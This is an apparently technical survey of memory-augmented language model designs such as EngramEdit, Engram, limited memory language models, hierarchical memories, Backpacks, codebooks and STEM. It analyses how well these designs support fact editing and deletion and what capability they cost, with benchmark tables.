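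In the table, however, the baselines preserve more unrelated knowledge on ZsRE. EngramEdit lost 12.6% of previously correct answers, more than twice as many as MoEEdit. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines did better, but still describe unrelated knowledge as largely preserved. On CounterFact, the order was reversed. This may be because CounterFact's neighbour prompts share a relation with the edit, while ZsRE's unrelated questions do not. An edit to shared weights tends to spread to similar facts, whereas an edit to a phrase can affect any text that contains the phrase, whatever its subject.

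### Tracing errors to edited phrases

After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Cai and colleagues checked which edited phrases occurred in each test prompt. Before editing, the model answered 17,534 of 20,000 neighbour prompts correctly. After editing, it got 567 of these (3.2%) wrong, and 523 of those 567 prompts (92%) contained at least one edited phrase.

Among prompts without an edited phrase, only 0.28% of the correct answers, or 44 cases, became wrong after editing. In theory there should have been none, since the model reads nothing new for these prompts. Cai and colleagues suspect small numerical differences between runs. These figures imply that about 15,700 of the initially correct prompts contained no edited phrase and about 1,800 contained one. Between a quarter and a third of those 1,800 went wrong, so specificity is high only because few test prompts contain an edited phrase.

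In 452 of the 567 errors, the only edited phrases in the prompt belonged to facts other than the one being tested. Testing one edit at a time would miss these errors. They will probably become more common as edits accumulate, because more texts will contain an edited phrase.

Failures to generalize have a similar explanation. Of 4,000 rewordings the editor had not seen, 98% contained a phrase it had changed for that fact, and the edit worked on at least 97% of those. The other 78 had either no edited phrases or only phrases from other edits. The edit failed on about 70 of them, which was half of all the failures.

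Removing the edits confirms that the new answers depend on them. Each fact uses 4.7 edited phrases on average. When Cai and colleagues removed the edits for the fact being tested, 5,228 of 5,850 successful prompts failed. Removing the same number of edits from other facts caused no failures.

### Facts that compete for a row

The method continued to work up to 5,000 edits, but mainly because the facts seldom shared rows. Only 285 of the 22,778 edited phrases were shared between facts, and only 433 of the 5,000 facts used a shared phrase. Even on the prompt used in the edit, the editor failed for 48 of those 433 facts (11%), compared with 1 of the other 4,567.

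Li's results with personal facts fit this pattern, since recall held up only when each fact had its own rows. Li wrote each fact at the last words before the answer, which are often similar across facts, whereas Cai and colleagues wrote it at the subject's name, which usually differs. The models also differ enormously in size, so the position of the edit is probably not the only reason.

If a person's name has at least two tokens, the two-token phrase lies inside the name, so two edits about that person would nearly always share rows. Since only 433 of the 5,000 facts shared any row, few can have had the same subject as another edit. Correcting ten facts about one company would create far more competition for rows, and nobody has tested EngramEdit on such edits.

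Unedited facts about the same subject are at risk for the same reason. The penalty on changes after "[subject] is a" gives them some protection, but neither benchmark tests whether they change.

### General tasks

Cai and colleagues also tested six general tasks as the CounterFact edits accumulated. After 5,000 edits, EngramEdit kept over 96% of the original average F1. Scores for classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical did not change, and scores on three other tasks stayed within four points of where they started. The score fell more on MRPC, a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The two sentences can contain different edited phrases, so the edits may make their representations less similar. Simple memory finetuning at the subject showed a similar pattern.

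Each task had only 100 examples, so a change of a few points could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues do not report held-out loss, so it is unclear whether the edited model would meet the limits that Hewitt and colleagues set for Backpack edits.

### Writing out the missing name

One case in MQuAKE, the test of chained facts, changes Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom and the British head of state from Elizabeth II to Emmerson Mnangagwa. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen. The question doesn't contain "United Kingdom", so the model reads the rows for the second edit only if it writes out that name itself.

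After edits for 3,000 such cases, the model answered about 6% of questions correctly when it had to reply at once, no better than after finetuning the experts. When it reasoned step by step, EngramEdit's score rose to about 25%, while the best baseline, again finetuning, scored 8.5%. EngramEdit scored 36.9% on questions that need two facts, 20.1% on those that need three and 15.1% on those that need four.

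Reasoning in words clearly helps, but three quarters of the cases still failed, even though the model only had to answer one of several versions of each question correctly. The reasoning and answer together were limited to 128 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longer chains.

### Adding phrase memory to a finished model

Engram Adapter is the closest relative of EngramEdit for models without such tables. In *When to Adapt*, Hou and Wang (2026) attached a phrase memory to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and left the original parameters fixed. They used it to adapt the models to a whole field, such as news or medicine, so their results concern domain training rather than editing single facts.

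The adapter looks up phrases at four layers. Each phrase hashes to four rows, and the adapter marks every row it uses during training. After training, it uses a phrase's rows only if all four are marked. This is meant to turn the adapter on for familiar phrases from the training field and keep it off for other text. A gate then scales the rows' output.

On the larger model, training the adapter on 10,000 news articles raised accuracy at sorting news from 79.5% to 86.5%, and average accuracy on 12 legal tasks went from 71.9% to 72.5%. LoRA reached 90.3% on news but fell to 44.7% on the legal tasks. With a lower learning rate, LoRA scored about the same as the adapter on news (87.0%) but still fell to 61.1% on the legal tasks. The contrast was weaker on the smaller model, where one LoRA setting did about as well as the adapter on the unrelated tasks and learned more about news.

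In the two pairings of fields with the most overlap, the adapter switched on at 26% to 28% of the tokens in text from the other field, despite the marks. Hou and Wang say this happens because natural phrases overlap and the four hash functions tend to collide together. Even so, the adapter changed the hidden state by only 0.08% of its length on average. They attribute this small change to the gate and to unrelated rows cancelling out. The gate can't account for most of the reduction, because its average value on such text was 0.60 to 0.66, which removes less than half of the signal.

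A model's answers can change even when its average accuracy barely does. When Hou and Wang gave medical questions to a model with the news adapter, accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60%, but 7.55% of the predictions changed, with 3.80% of all questions going from right to wrong and 3.75% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, so accuracy, like specificity on ZsRE, misses nearly all of the side effects.

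It is also unclear whether the adapter learned to recognize news or the wording of the task. Hou and Wang end each prompt with a fixed instruction, such as "Based on the article, choose its category." Its phrases occur in every training example, so they could activate the adapter regardless of the article's topic. Testing the same articles with a different instruction would show which one the adapter responds to.

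## Does the knowledge sit in the part that is edited?

Changing a model's answer through an edit doesn't show where the model stored the old one. The table rows that EngramEdit changes may have held the original fact, or the backbone may still hold it but produce a weaker signal than the new rows do. When Cai and colleagues disabled the edits for a fact, the model went back to favouring the original answer on average. This result fits both explanations, because EngramEdit had kept the original rows alongside the new vectors.

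Where a fact is stored affects locality. If the old fact remains in the backbone, the model can still produce it when a question's wording doesn't activate the edited component, and can still use it to answer questions that involve the fact only indirectly. This matters even more for deletion, such as when someone asks a company to remove their private details from a model.

### Overriding a fact and removing it

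In two hypothetical models, the backbone and the component each add to the scores for "French" and "English" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue.

| | Model A, French / English | Model B, French / English |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 6 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Component before the edit | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Total before the edit | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Component after the edit | 0 / 8 | 0 / 8 |
| Total after the edit | 6 / 9 | 1 / 9 |
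| Component switched off | 6 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Both models behave identically before the edit, and both pass an efficacy test after it. In model B the edit removes the old fact, because the fact was stored only in the edited component. Model A also stores the fact elsewhere, so the edit only overrides it. If a reworded prompt does not activate the component, model A still favors "French" by a factor of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, while model B favors neither answer.

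GRACE is an extreme case of overriding, since deleting its record restores the old answer. Li's edits to table rows also succeeded, although the table could not have held the invented facts beforehand. Li writes that a new row "overrides a near-final prediction". A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control an answer, but not that the model learned to store such answers there.

Switching the component off gives better evidence, especially if the experimenter compares factual questions with reading questions, where the passage contains the answer. If the removal damages the model generally, accuracy should fall on both kinds of question. If the component is a database, the experimenter can also delete a record, ask the model for the deleted fact, and compare the result with that of a model that never learned it.

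Neither test rules out a second copy of the knowledge elsewhere in the model. A test for that would compare the model without its component to an ordinary model of similar size trained on the same text. If the model scores 60 with its component and 30 without it, and the ordinary model scores 32, the model relies heavily on the component, but its backbone has learned nearly as much as the ordinary model.

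### Switching off Engram

Cheng and colleagues tested their 27-billion-parameter model, which has 5.7 billion parameters in phrase tables, by suppressing this memory's output while the model ran and leaving the backbone unchanged. The model kept between 29% (TriviaQA) and 44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge. On reading comprehension, it kept between 81% and 93% (C3, a Chinese multiple-choice test).

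They conclude that the memory is the model's main store of factual knowledge. The contrast is large and hard to explain by general damage alone. But the percentages for reading make the backbone look slightly better than it is, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. If a score of 80% on a four-option test drops to 65%, the model keeps about 81% of its score but loses more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%.

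The results are harder to interpret when compared with models that never had a memory. If the retained shares apply to the scores in the main results, switching off the memory cut TriviaQA accuracy from 50.7% to about 15%. An ordinary mixture of experts with the same total number of parameters scored 48.8% after the same training. A dense model with only 4.1 billion parameters scored 33.0%, although the backbone left after the switch-off has about 21 billion. On C3, the same calculation gives a smaller fall, from 63.6% to about 59%, which is close to the mixture of experts' 60.1%.

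One explanation is that the backbone never learned many facts because the memory supplied them during training. Another is that the backbone holds more facts than it can retrieve once the memory is removed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that removing a part at inference that was present throughout training creates an inconsistency, which could add noise on tasks that combine several abilities. They therefore set those tasks aside and concentrated on factual knowledge and reading, where the contrast was clearest.

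The Engram paper's own analysis of the network gives the second explanation some support. In an example from earlier work, an ordinary transformer needs about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", its state first represents a country, then a title, and only later the person. Engram seems to shorten this process, since its states at layer 5 most resemble those at about layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model.

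The rows for "Princess of Wales" may therefore identify the person for the backbone, while later layers supply the facts about her. Switching off the memory would then stop the model from recalling facts that the rows never held. Scores on reading comprehension tests would fall less, because the passage states the facts and attention can find them there.

Briefly training the backbone without the memory, on text that contains none of the tested facts, could separate these explanations. If the factual scores recovered, the backbone must have held the answers. The switch-off test also covers whole benchmarks, so it can't show that the rows for one person's name hold the facts about that person, which is what an editor needs to know.

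Li repeated the test at a much smaller scale and found the same contrast in a far weaker form. Without the memory, the model kept 93.3% of its factual recall and 100% of its reading performance. An answer counted as recalled if it was among the five most likely next tokens. Li expected a smaller effect because the model was about a hundred times smaller and trained on about a thousandth of the text. But the result also means the backbone could supply nearly all the facts in this test by itself.

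But Li's edits worked well in these small models, so a table can be a good place to write new facts even when it holds little of what the model learned in training.

### Teaching a model to look facts up

Cheng and colleagues let training determine what went into the table. A more direct approach is to keep facts out of the training signal. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to query an external database. This design is now called a limited memory language model.

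GPT-4o first marked the facts in a small set of documents. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. A smaller model was trained on these examples and then marked up about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million records.

In the marked-up text, a lookup comes just before the fact. After "Napoleon was born on", the text contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, the value from the database, and then the date again as part of the sentence. The training loss is

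L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum leaves out the retrieved value and the marker that closes the lookup. The model learns to write the query but gets no reward for guessing the value.

The second copy of the date counts towards the loss, but by then the model can copy the date from the lookup. If copying gives a token a probability of 0.99, its loss is 0.01. Without the lookup, the probability might be 0.01 and the loss 4.6. With the lookup, training therefore does much less to make the weights memorize the date.

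When the finished model writes a query, the software compares it with the stored records and inserts the value of the closest match. If no record is similar enough, it inserts the word "unknown". An editor can change or delete a record without altering the model's parameters.

### Deleting the records of invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They trained an existing one-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, then trained it on the author data with the values left out of the loss. To make it forget 5% of the data, they deleted the matching records.

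TOFU tests statistically whether the model with deleted records responds to the deleted facts differently from a model trained only on the other 95%. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. The model with deleted records passed, and its performance on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts did not fall. Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model away from its old answers, lowered the general scores.

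This is good evidence that deletion works for facts that enter the model only through marked lookups, but weaker evidence that it works for facts from ordinary pretraining. Nobody had written about the invented authors before the experiment, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained everything about them. A real person's birthplace may appear in hundreds of documents, and the annotator may miss some mentions. A p-value above 0.05 can also occur when a difference exists but the test is too weak to detect it.

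They also tracked the loss on the retrieved values during training. It fell quickly with ordinary finetuning and stayed high when the values were left out, which they take as a sign that the weights had not stored the facts. But a model trained without the values gets no training in what to write at that point in a lookup, so it could do badly there even if it could recall the fact in a normal sentence.

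### What remains without the database

A better check is to block lookups and make the model answer from its weights. Zhao and colleagues did this with a model of 382 million parameters. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the check on a newer version of the design, which uses the model's hidden state as the query and free-form text as the values. They trained two such models with 360 million parameters each, one on Wikipedia and the other on 90 billion tokens of educational web text.

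The table compares each model with an ordinary model that has the same architecture and training text. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement. PopQA contains questions about less well-known subjects, and FactScore is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. The last column is the score without the database divided by the ordinary model's score.

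| Model | Test | Ordinary model | With database | Without database | Share of ordinary score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Wikipedia | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 74 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Wikipedia | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 91 |
| Feldman and colleagues, Wikipedia | TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 | 80 |
| Feldman and colleagues, Wikipedia | PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 | 83 |
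| Feldman and colleagues, Wikipedia | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 | 59 |
| Feldman and colleagues, Wikipedia | FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 | 187 |
| Feldman and colleagues, web text | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 49 |
| Feldman and colleagues, web text | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 92 |
| Feldman and colleagues, web text | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 66 |
| Feldman and colleagues, web text | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 | 136 |

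Both papers emphasize the large drops in score when the database is off. On TriviaQA, for example, the Wikipedia model falls from 31.4 to 6.0. But an ordinary model of that size scores only 7.5, so most of the drop comes from losing answers that a model this small would not have memorized.

The share of the ordinary score is a better measure of what training kept out of the weights, and it varies widely. On TriviaQA, the model trained on web text lost about half of an ordinary model's score, the clearest sign in the table that knowledge moved out of the weights. PopQA shows almost no such effect, because small models store little knowledge about obscure subjects, so there was little to move.

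The FactScore results show why these numbers don't measure memory alone. Without its database, the newer model made a larger share of supported claims than the ordinary model did. It is unlikely to have memorized more facts, since training left them out of the loss. It may have written vaguer biographies with fewer claims that could be wrong. A model can also score on T-REx by guessing plausibly. One T-REx statement gives a man's name, birth year and Indian nationality, and leaves out his profession, "actor". A model could often complete such sentences without knowing anything about the person.

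Still, the weights probably hold some facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge "still remains unremoved". When they filtered the annotator's training examples, they dropped lookups that the preceding text did not support, so the annotator presumably learned to leave similar facts unmarked. Those facts count towards the loss as in any other model.

The scores without the database could also understate what the weights hold. In training, a marked fact nearly always came with a lookup, so blocking the lookup puts these models in an unfamiliar situation, much as turning off the memory does for Engram. Briefly training them to answer without lookups might bring out more of what the weights hold, so the scores without the database can't prove that a deleted fact is gone.

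General language ability, however, separates well from the database. On standard tests of language understanding, both versions of the design scored about the same as ordinary models. The models don't need to memorize most of the facts to process language well, but the weights that process language still store some of them, so the facts are only partly separated from language processing.

### Copies within the database

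The database itself can also hold a second copy of a fact. The one that Zhao and colleagues built has 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million different names for relations. With so many names, the same fact probably appears under several of them, such as "birth date" and "date of birth". If an editor deletes one record, a query can still match another that is close enough in meaning.

The newer version makes this more likely. It stores a record for every marked piece of text, or about 240 million for Wikipedia. If twenty articles mention a person's birthplace, the database may contain twenty records of it, and correcting one leaves nineteen unchanged. Each record is linked to its source document, so removing everything from one document should be easy, but removing one fact requires finding all its versions. Feldman and colleagues' system also passed the TOFU deletion test, where every author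 is invented and the records to delete are known in advance.

The database seems to control the answer once a lookup succeeds. When Feldman and colleagues examined their web-text model's errors on PopQA, most came from retrieving the wrong record, fewer from failing to look anything up, and very few from misusing a correct record. An edited record would therefore probably override an old answer in the weights. But the records in this test were true, and a false value that contradicts the weights would be a harder test. Zhao and colleagues mention editing benchmarks as a possible use of their design, but their reported experiment tests deletion.

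### Memories for rare topics

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried to separate rare knowledge from common knowledge without marking individual facts. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, continuing until there were four levels. Each group can have its own block of parameters. For each question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to the feed-forward layers of a small backbone model.

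The backbone learns from every document, while a block learns only from documents in its group. A block at the first level therefore gets updates about 16 times less often than the backbone, and one at the third level about 4,096 times less often. Pouransari and colleagues expect rare facts to survive better in deeper blocks, because later training on unrelated topics can't overwrite them there. Common facts appear in so many documents that the backbone learns them anyway.

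To measure what the topic blocks contribute, they also trained a generic block of the same size for use with any question. Replacing the topic blocks with the generic one is a fairer test than switching the memory off, because it removes topic knowledge without shrinking the model, and the backbone was also trained with the generic block. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six benchmarks that need mostly common knowledge and seven that need more specific knowledge.

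| Backbone | Common, generic block | Common, topic blocks | Specific, generic block | Specific, topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9 | 48.7 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 55.5 | 56.1 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

The topic blocks hardly affect common knowledge and add about four points on specific knowledge. This is the expected pattern, but most of the specific score remains without them. An ordinary 410-million-parameter model with the same total amount of training scored 41.1% on these tests, slightly below the 41.8% with the generic block. So there is no sign in these averages that the backbone gave up specific knowledge to the memory. It seems to have learned about as much as an ordinary model, while the topic blocks added more on top. (The generic block gives it about a tenth more parameters, which may hide a small loss.)

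The effects are larger for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. An ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model got 17% right for the elements that its training data mentioned least often, and adding the memory raised this to 83%. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory in the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy over all elements fell from 70% to 20%.

This shows that most of these answers came from the blocked part and that the model had no equally good copy elsewhere. The experiment measured only atomic numbers, so it doesn't show how much other knowledge the blocking removed. A sixteenth of the memory is about 800 million parameters, trained on roughly 200 million documents if the groups are equal in size. Even the smallest blocks cover about 780,000 documents each, so blocking one could remove a topic but not an individual fact. Pouransari and colleagues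 call the atomic-number result preliminary.

The separation is a matter of degree in all these designs, and for the hierarchical memories it depends on how well the backbone has already learned the fact. Pouransari and colleagues also added memories to already trained models without changing the original parameters. For Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2%, so nearly all the correct answers depended on the memory. For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, accuracy was 96.6% both before and after. Its original weights already held almost all the answers, so an edit to the new memory could only override them, and deleting the memory would leave them intact.

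## What capability do these designs cost?

Compared with a dense transformer, these designs may perform worse in general or need more parameters or compute. Published estimates of the difference vary widely. One codebook model performs about as well as an ordinary model well under half its size, while a model with phrase tables beats a mixture of experts of the same size. Some of this variation comes from the designs, and some from what the experimenters held equal.

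### What should a comparison hold equal?

STEM replaces one matrix in some feed-forward layers with a table of token vectors. Sadhukhan and colleagues trained a STEM model and a dense transformer on the same trillion tokens. STEM averaged 56.63% accuracy over eight tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science, compared with 55.82% for the dense model. It also needed slightly less computation, with 2.83 billion operations per token instead of 3.00 billion. But it has 6.75 billion parameters, 4.5 times as many as the dense model's 1.50 billion.

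STEM therefore performs slightly better than a dense model that uses the same amount of computation. A dense model with the same amount of storage would have 6.75 billion parameters. It would probably perform much better than STEM, but it would need more than four times the computation. In either comparison, the models must also be trained on the same amount of text, since a model usually improves with more.

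Like a model with a large table, a mixture of experts has far more parameters than it uses on any one token, which makes it a tougher baseline than a dense model. If a model with a large table beats only a dense model, its size may explain the whole gain, and the same parameters might have helped more as experts. The main comparisons differ a lot in how well they control for size, although both models in each pair trained on the same amount of text.

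| Design / baseline | Total parameters | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack / transformer | 170M / 124M | Higher for the Backpack |
| Memory layers / dense transformer | about 72B / 8B | About equal |
| STEM / dense transformer | 6.75B / 1.50B | 6% lower for STEM |
| Engram / mixture of experts | 26.7B / 26.7B | Equal |

### Backpacks need more parameters

In their 2023 experiments, Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a transformer the same size as the Backpack's internal transformer, which computes the sense weights. The Backpack's sense vectors add more parameters, which they call a tax for the interface.

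The table compares three such pairs. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict the last word of a passage. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. The last column gives a rough estimate of the perplexity a transformer would reach with as many parameters as the Backpack, based on a power-law curve fitted to the transformers' results.

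| Parameters, Backpack / transformer | Perplexity on OpenWebText | LAMBADA (% correct) | BLiMP (% correct) | Estimated perplexity at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40M / 30M | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7 / 21.3 | 75.6 / 77.8 | 30.7 |
| 100M / 70M | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6 / 29.7 | 76.2 / 80.4 | 21.7 |
| 170M / 124M | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5 / 34.9 | 76.3 / 81.9 | 18.2 |

The largest Backpack matches a smaller transformer on OpenWebText and does better on LAMBADA. It also has a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, at 40.9 against 42.2. But the Backpacks' advantage on OpenWebText shrinks from 8% to almost nothing as the models grow. Compared with transformers of equal size, their estimated disadvantage grows from about 3% to about 11%. The Backpacks also took longer to converge.

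Grammar is the clearest weakness. From the smallest model to the largest, the transformers gain 4.1 points on BLiMP and the Backpacks gain 0.7, so the transformers' lead grows from 2.2 points to 5.6. Hewitt and colleagues don't explain this, but it may be because a Backpack can only add up fixed vectors, which makes some grammatical choices awkward to express. Chen and Kim's course project found that whether the model chose a singular or plural verb depended largely on how strongly it weighted one sense vector for "the".

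Perplexity also improves with more senses per word. In 100-million-parameter Backpacks trained for half as long, it fell from 38.6 with one sense to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. A word with a single sense pushes the prediction in the same direction in every context. Producing more senses also requires a larger network, so part of the improvement may come from the extra parameters.

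### What the codebook bottleneck removes

A codebook replaces a layer's output with the sum of k stored codes. How much capability the model loses depends mainly on k and on which layers have codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues report the following results for their two natural-language models.

| Model | Version | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 21M | Original | 1.82 | 56.22 |
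| Stories, 21M | Finetuned without codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27 |
| Stories, 21M | Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91 |
| Stories, 21M | Feed-forward codebooks, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47 |
| Wikipedia, 410M | Finetuned without codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| Wikipedia, 160M | Finetuned without codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75 |
| Wikipedia, 410M | Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| Wikipedia, 410M | Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44 |
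| Wikipedia, 410M | Feed-forward codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47 |
| Wikipedia, 410M | Feed-forward codebooks, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46 |

The story model with attention codebooks at k = 8 is 1.7 points more accurate than the original model. But finetuning the original without codebooks raises its accuracy even more, and compared with that finetuned model, the codebooks lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

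The Wikipedia model loses more capability. With k = 8, the setting used in the topic-steering experiments, its accuracy falls by 3.8 points and it performs about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Its loss rises by 14%, whereas the loosest limit in the Backpack editing experiments allowed an edit to raise the loss by 0.1%. The codebooks would also add about 246 million parameters, with 10,000 codes of 64 numbers on each of the 384 attention heads.

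Larger values of k recover much of the loss but make the codes less informative. The finite-state experiments also show that next-token accuracy, a standard measure, can barely reflect the damage. The k = 1 model that made so many invalid transitions still scored 45.3%, against 46.4% without codebooks. Each state has ten equally likely successors, so even a model that has learned the rules perfectly often predicts the wrong digit, and its accuracy is only slightly higher than that of a model that breaks them.

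The share of valid transitions rose from 63.7% with k = 1 to 76.3% with k = 4 and 91.5% with k = 16. Codebook size also varied between these runs, from 2,000 to 20,000 codes, so k may not account for all of the improvement.

In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks and left the rest of the network unchanged, and performance was significantly worse.

### Large memories help most with facts

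Product-key memory adds many slots but reads only a few for each token. Berges and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without such memories. The table shows their results for a base model of 1.3 billion parameters. HotpotQA asks questions that require two facts, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. PEER is a related design in which each slot holds a pair of vectors that act as a tiny network.

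| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3B | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.1 | 31.5 | 15.2 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6B | 12.3 | 42.5 | 15.4 | 73.3 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4B | 13.7 | 42.9 | 16.7 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 16 million slots | 35.6B | 20.1 | 58.7 | 20.7 | 76.4 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 138.7B | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 | 77.3 |
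| Llama 2, dense | 7B | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.4 |

The first four models need nearly the same computation per token, and the three sparse ones have about the same number of parameters. The memory model clearly does best on factual questions. However, the mixture of experts looks like a weak baseline, because it scored lower on TriviaQA than the dense model despite having 2.7 times as many parameters. It had only four experts per layer, and Berges and colleagues assigned tokens to experts by one rule in training and another in evaluation. In the Engram experiments, a mixture of experts beat a dense model on TriviaQA by 15.8 points.

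The largest memory brings the 1.3-billion-parameter model close to Llama 2 on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 took ten times as much computation to train. The gap is wider on NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA. Returns also diminish as the memory grows. Going from 16 million to 64 million slots adds 103 billion parameters, but raises the score by 3.5 points on TriviaQA, only 0.6 on NaturalQuestions and none on HotpotQA. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up about 277 gigabytes, compared with about 14 for Llama 2.

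Berges and colleagues also added 64 billion memory parameters to a model with 8 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, OpenBookQA tests elementary science, and HumanEval and MBPP test writing short programs.

| Test | Dense, 200B tokens | Memory, 200B tokens | Dense, 1T tokens | Memory, 1T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.4 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
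| TriviaQA | 51.7 | 57.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 18.6 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| HotpotQA | 20.4 | 21.8 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| HellaSwag | 54.0 | 54.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval | 21.3 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| MBPP | 30.8 | 29.4 | 44.2 | 42.2 |

After a trillion tokens, the memory still helps with facts, but the model does slightly worse on PIQA and two points worse on MBPP. The gain on HumanEval amounts to three of its 164 problems. Berges and colleagues note that the gains are larger early in training and suggest that memory helps a model learn facts faster. The gains on MMLU and TriviaQA did shrink with more training, but those on NaturalQuestions and HellaSwag grew. The experiment included no mixture of experts at this size, so it can't show whether 64 billion parameters of experts would have done better.

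Models that use the same amount of computation can still run at different speeds. Reading memory slots takes little arithmetic but moves a lot of data, and standard software does this inefficiently. Berges and colleagues made the lookup about six times faster by writing their own GPU code, but they say that efficient large-scale use would still take substantial engineering.

### STEM's gain depends on one test

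STEM's average gain of 0.81 points at the larger scale comes almost entirely from OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose from 39.84% to 45.90%. Without that test, the average gain would be 0.06 points. STEM did worse on ARC-Easy, which contains school science questions (65.95% against 66.98%), and on BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions (61.66% against 64.21%).

Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute the gains on OpenBookQA and the harder ARC-Challenge questions to a greater capacity for knowledge. But at the smaller scale, the standard STEM model scored 1.8 points below the dense model on OpenBookQA and 5.4 points above it on ARC-Easy, the opposite of the pattern at the larger scale. Differences of a few points on a single test therefore look unreliable in these results.

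After further training on 100 billion tokens that included more mathematics and code, STEM scored 2.2 points higher than the other model on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and 2.5 points higher on MMLU. Both models still scored close to chance on MMLU, at 32.4% and 29.9%.

The smaller models allow more comparisons. The hash-based mixture of experts in the table uses a fixed rule to assign each vocabulary token to an expert.

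| Version, based on a 350M model | Total parameters | Used per token | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37B | 0.37B | 49.72 |
| Hash-based mixture of experts | 1.22B | 0.37B | 50.58 |
| STEM in a third of layers | 1.14B | 0.35B | 50.90 |
| STEM in half of layers | 1.85B | 0.34B | 54.20 |
| STEM in all layers but the first | 3.25B | 0.30B | 53.43 |

STEM leads a sparse model of similar size by only 0.32 points. Using it in half the layers did much better, but there is no baseline with 1.85 billion parameters to compare it with. The 3–4% improvement that Sadhukhan and colleagues report therefore describes the small models better than the large one. STEM's advantage may be greater on long texts, which contain more distinct tokens and so use more rows of the tables. In a test of finding one sentence in a long document, its lead grew from 8.4% to 13% as the document got longer.

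### Engram against a mixture of experts

Cheng and colleagues provide the most convincing comparison. They took a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion parameters, cut the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55, and used the freed parameters for phrase tables with 5.7 billion parameters. The two models have the same total size, use 3.8 billion parameters per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model has larger phrase tables. In the results table, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and MATH consists of competition problems.

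| Test | Dense, 4.1B | Mixture of experts, 26.7B | Engram, 26.7B | Engram, 39.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.3 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MBPP | 35.4 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| MATH | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

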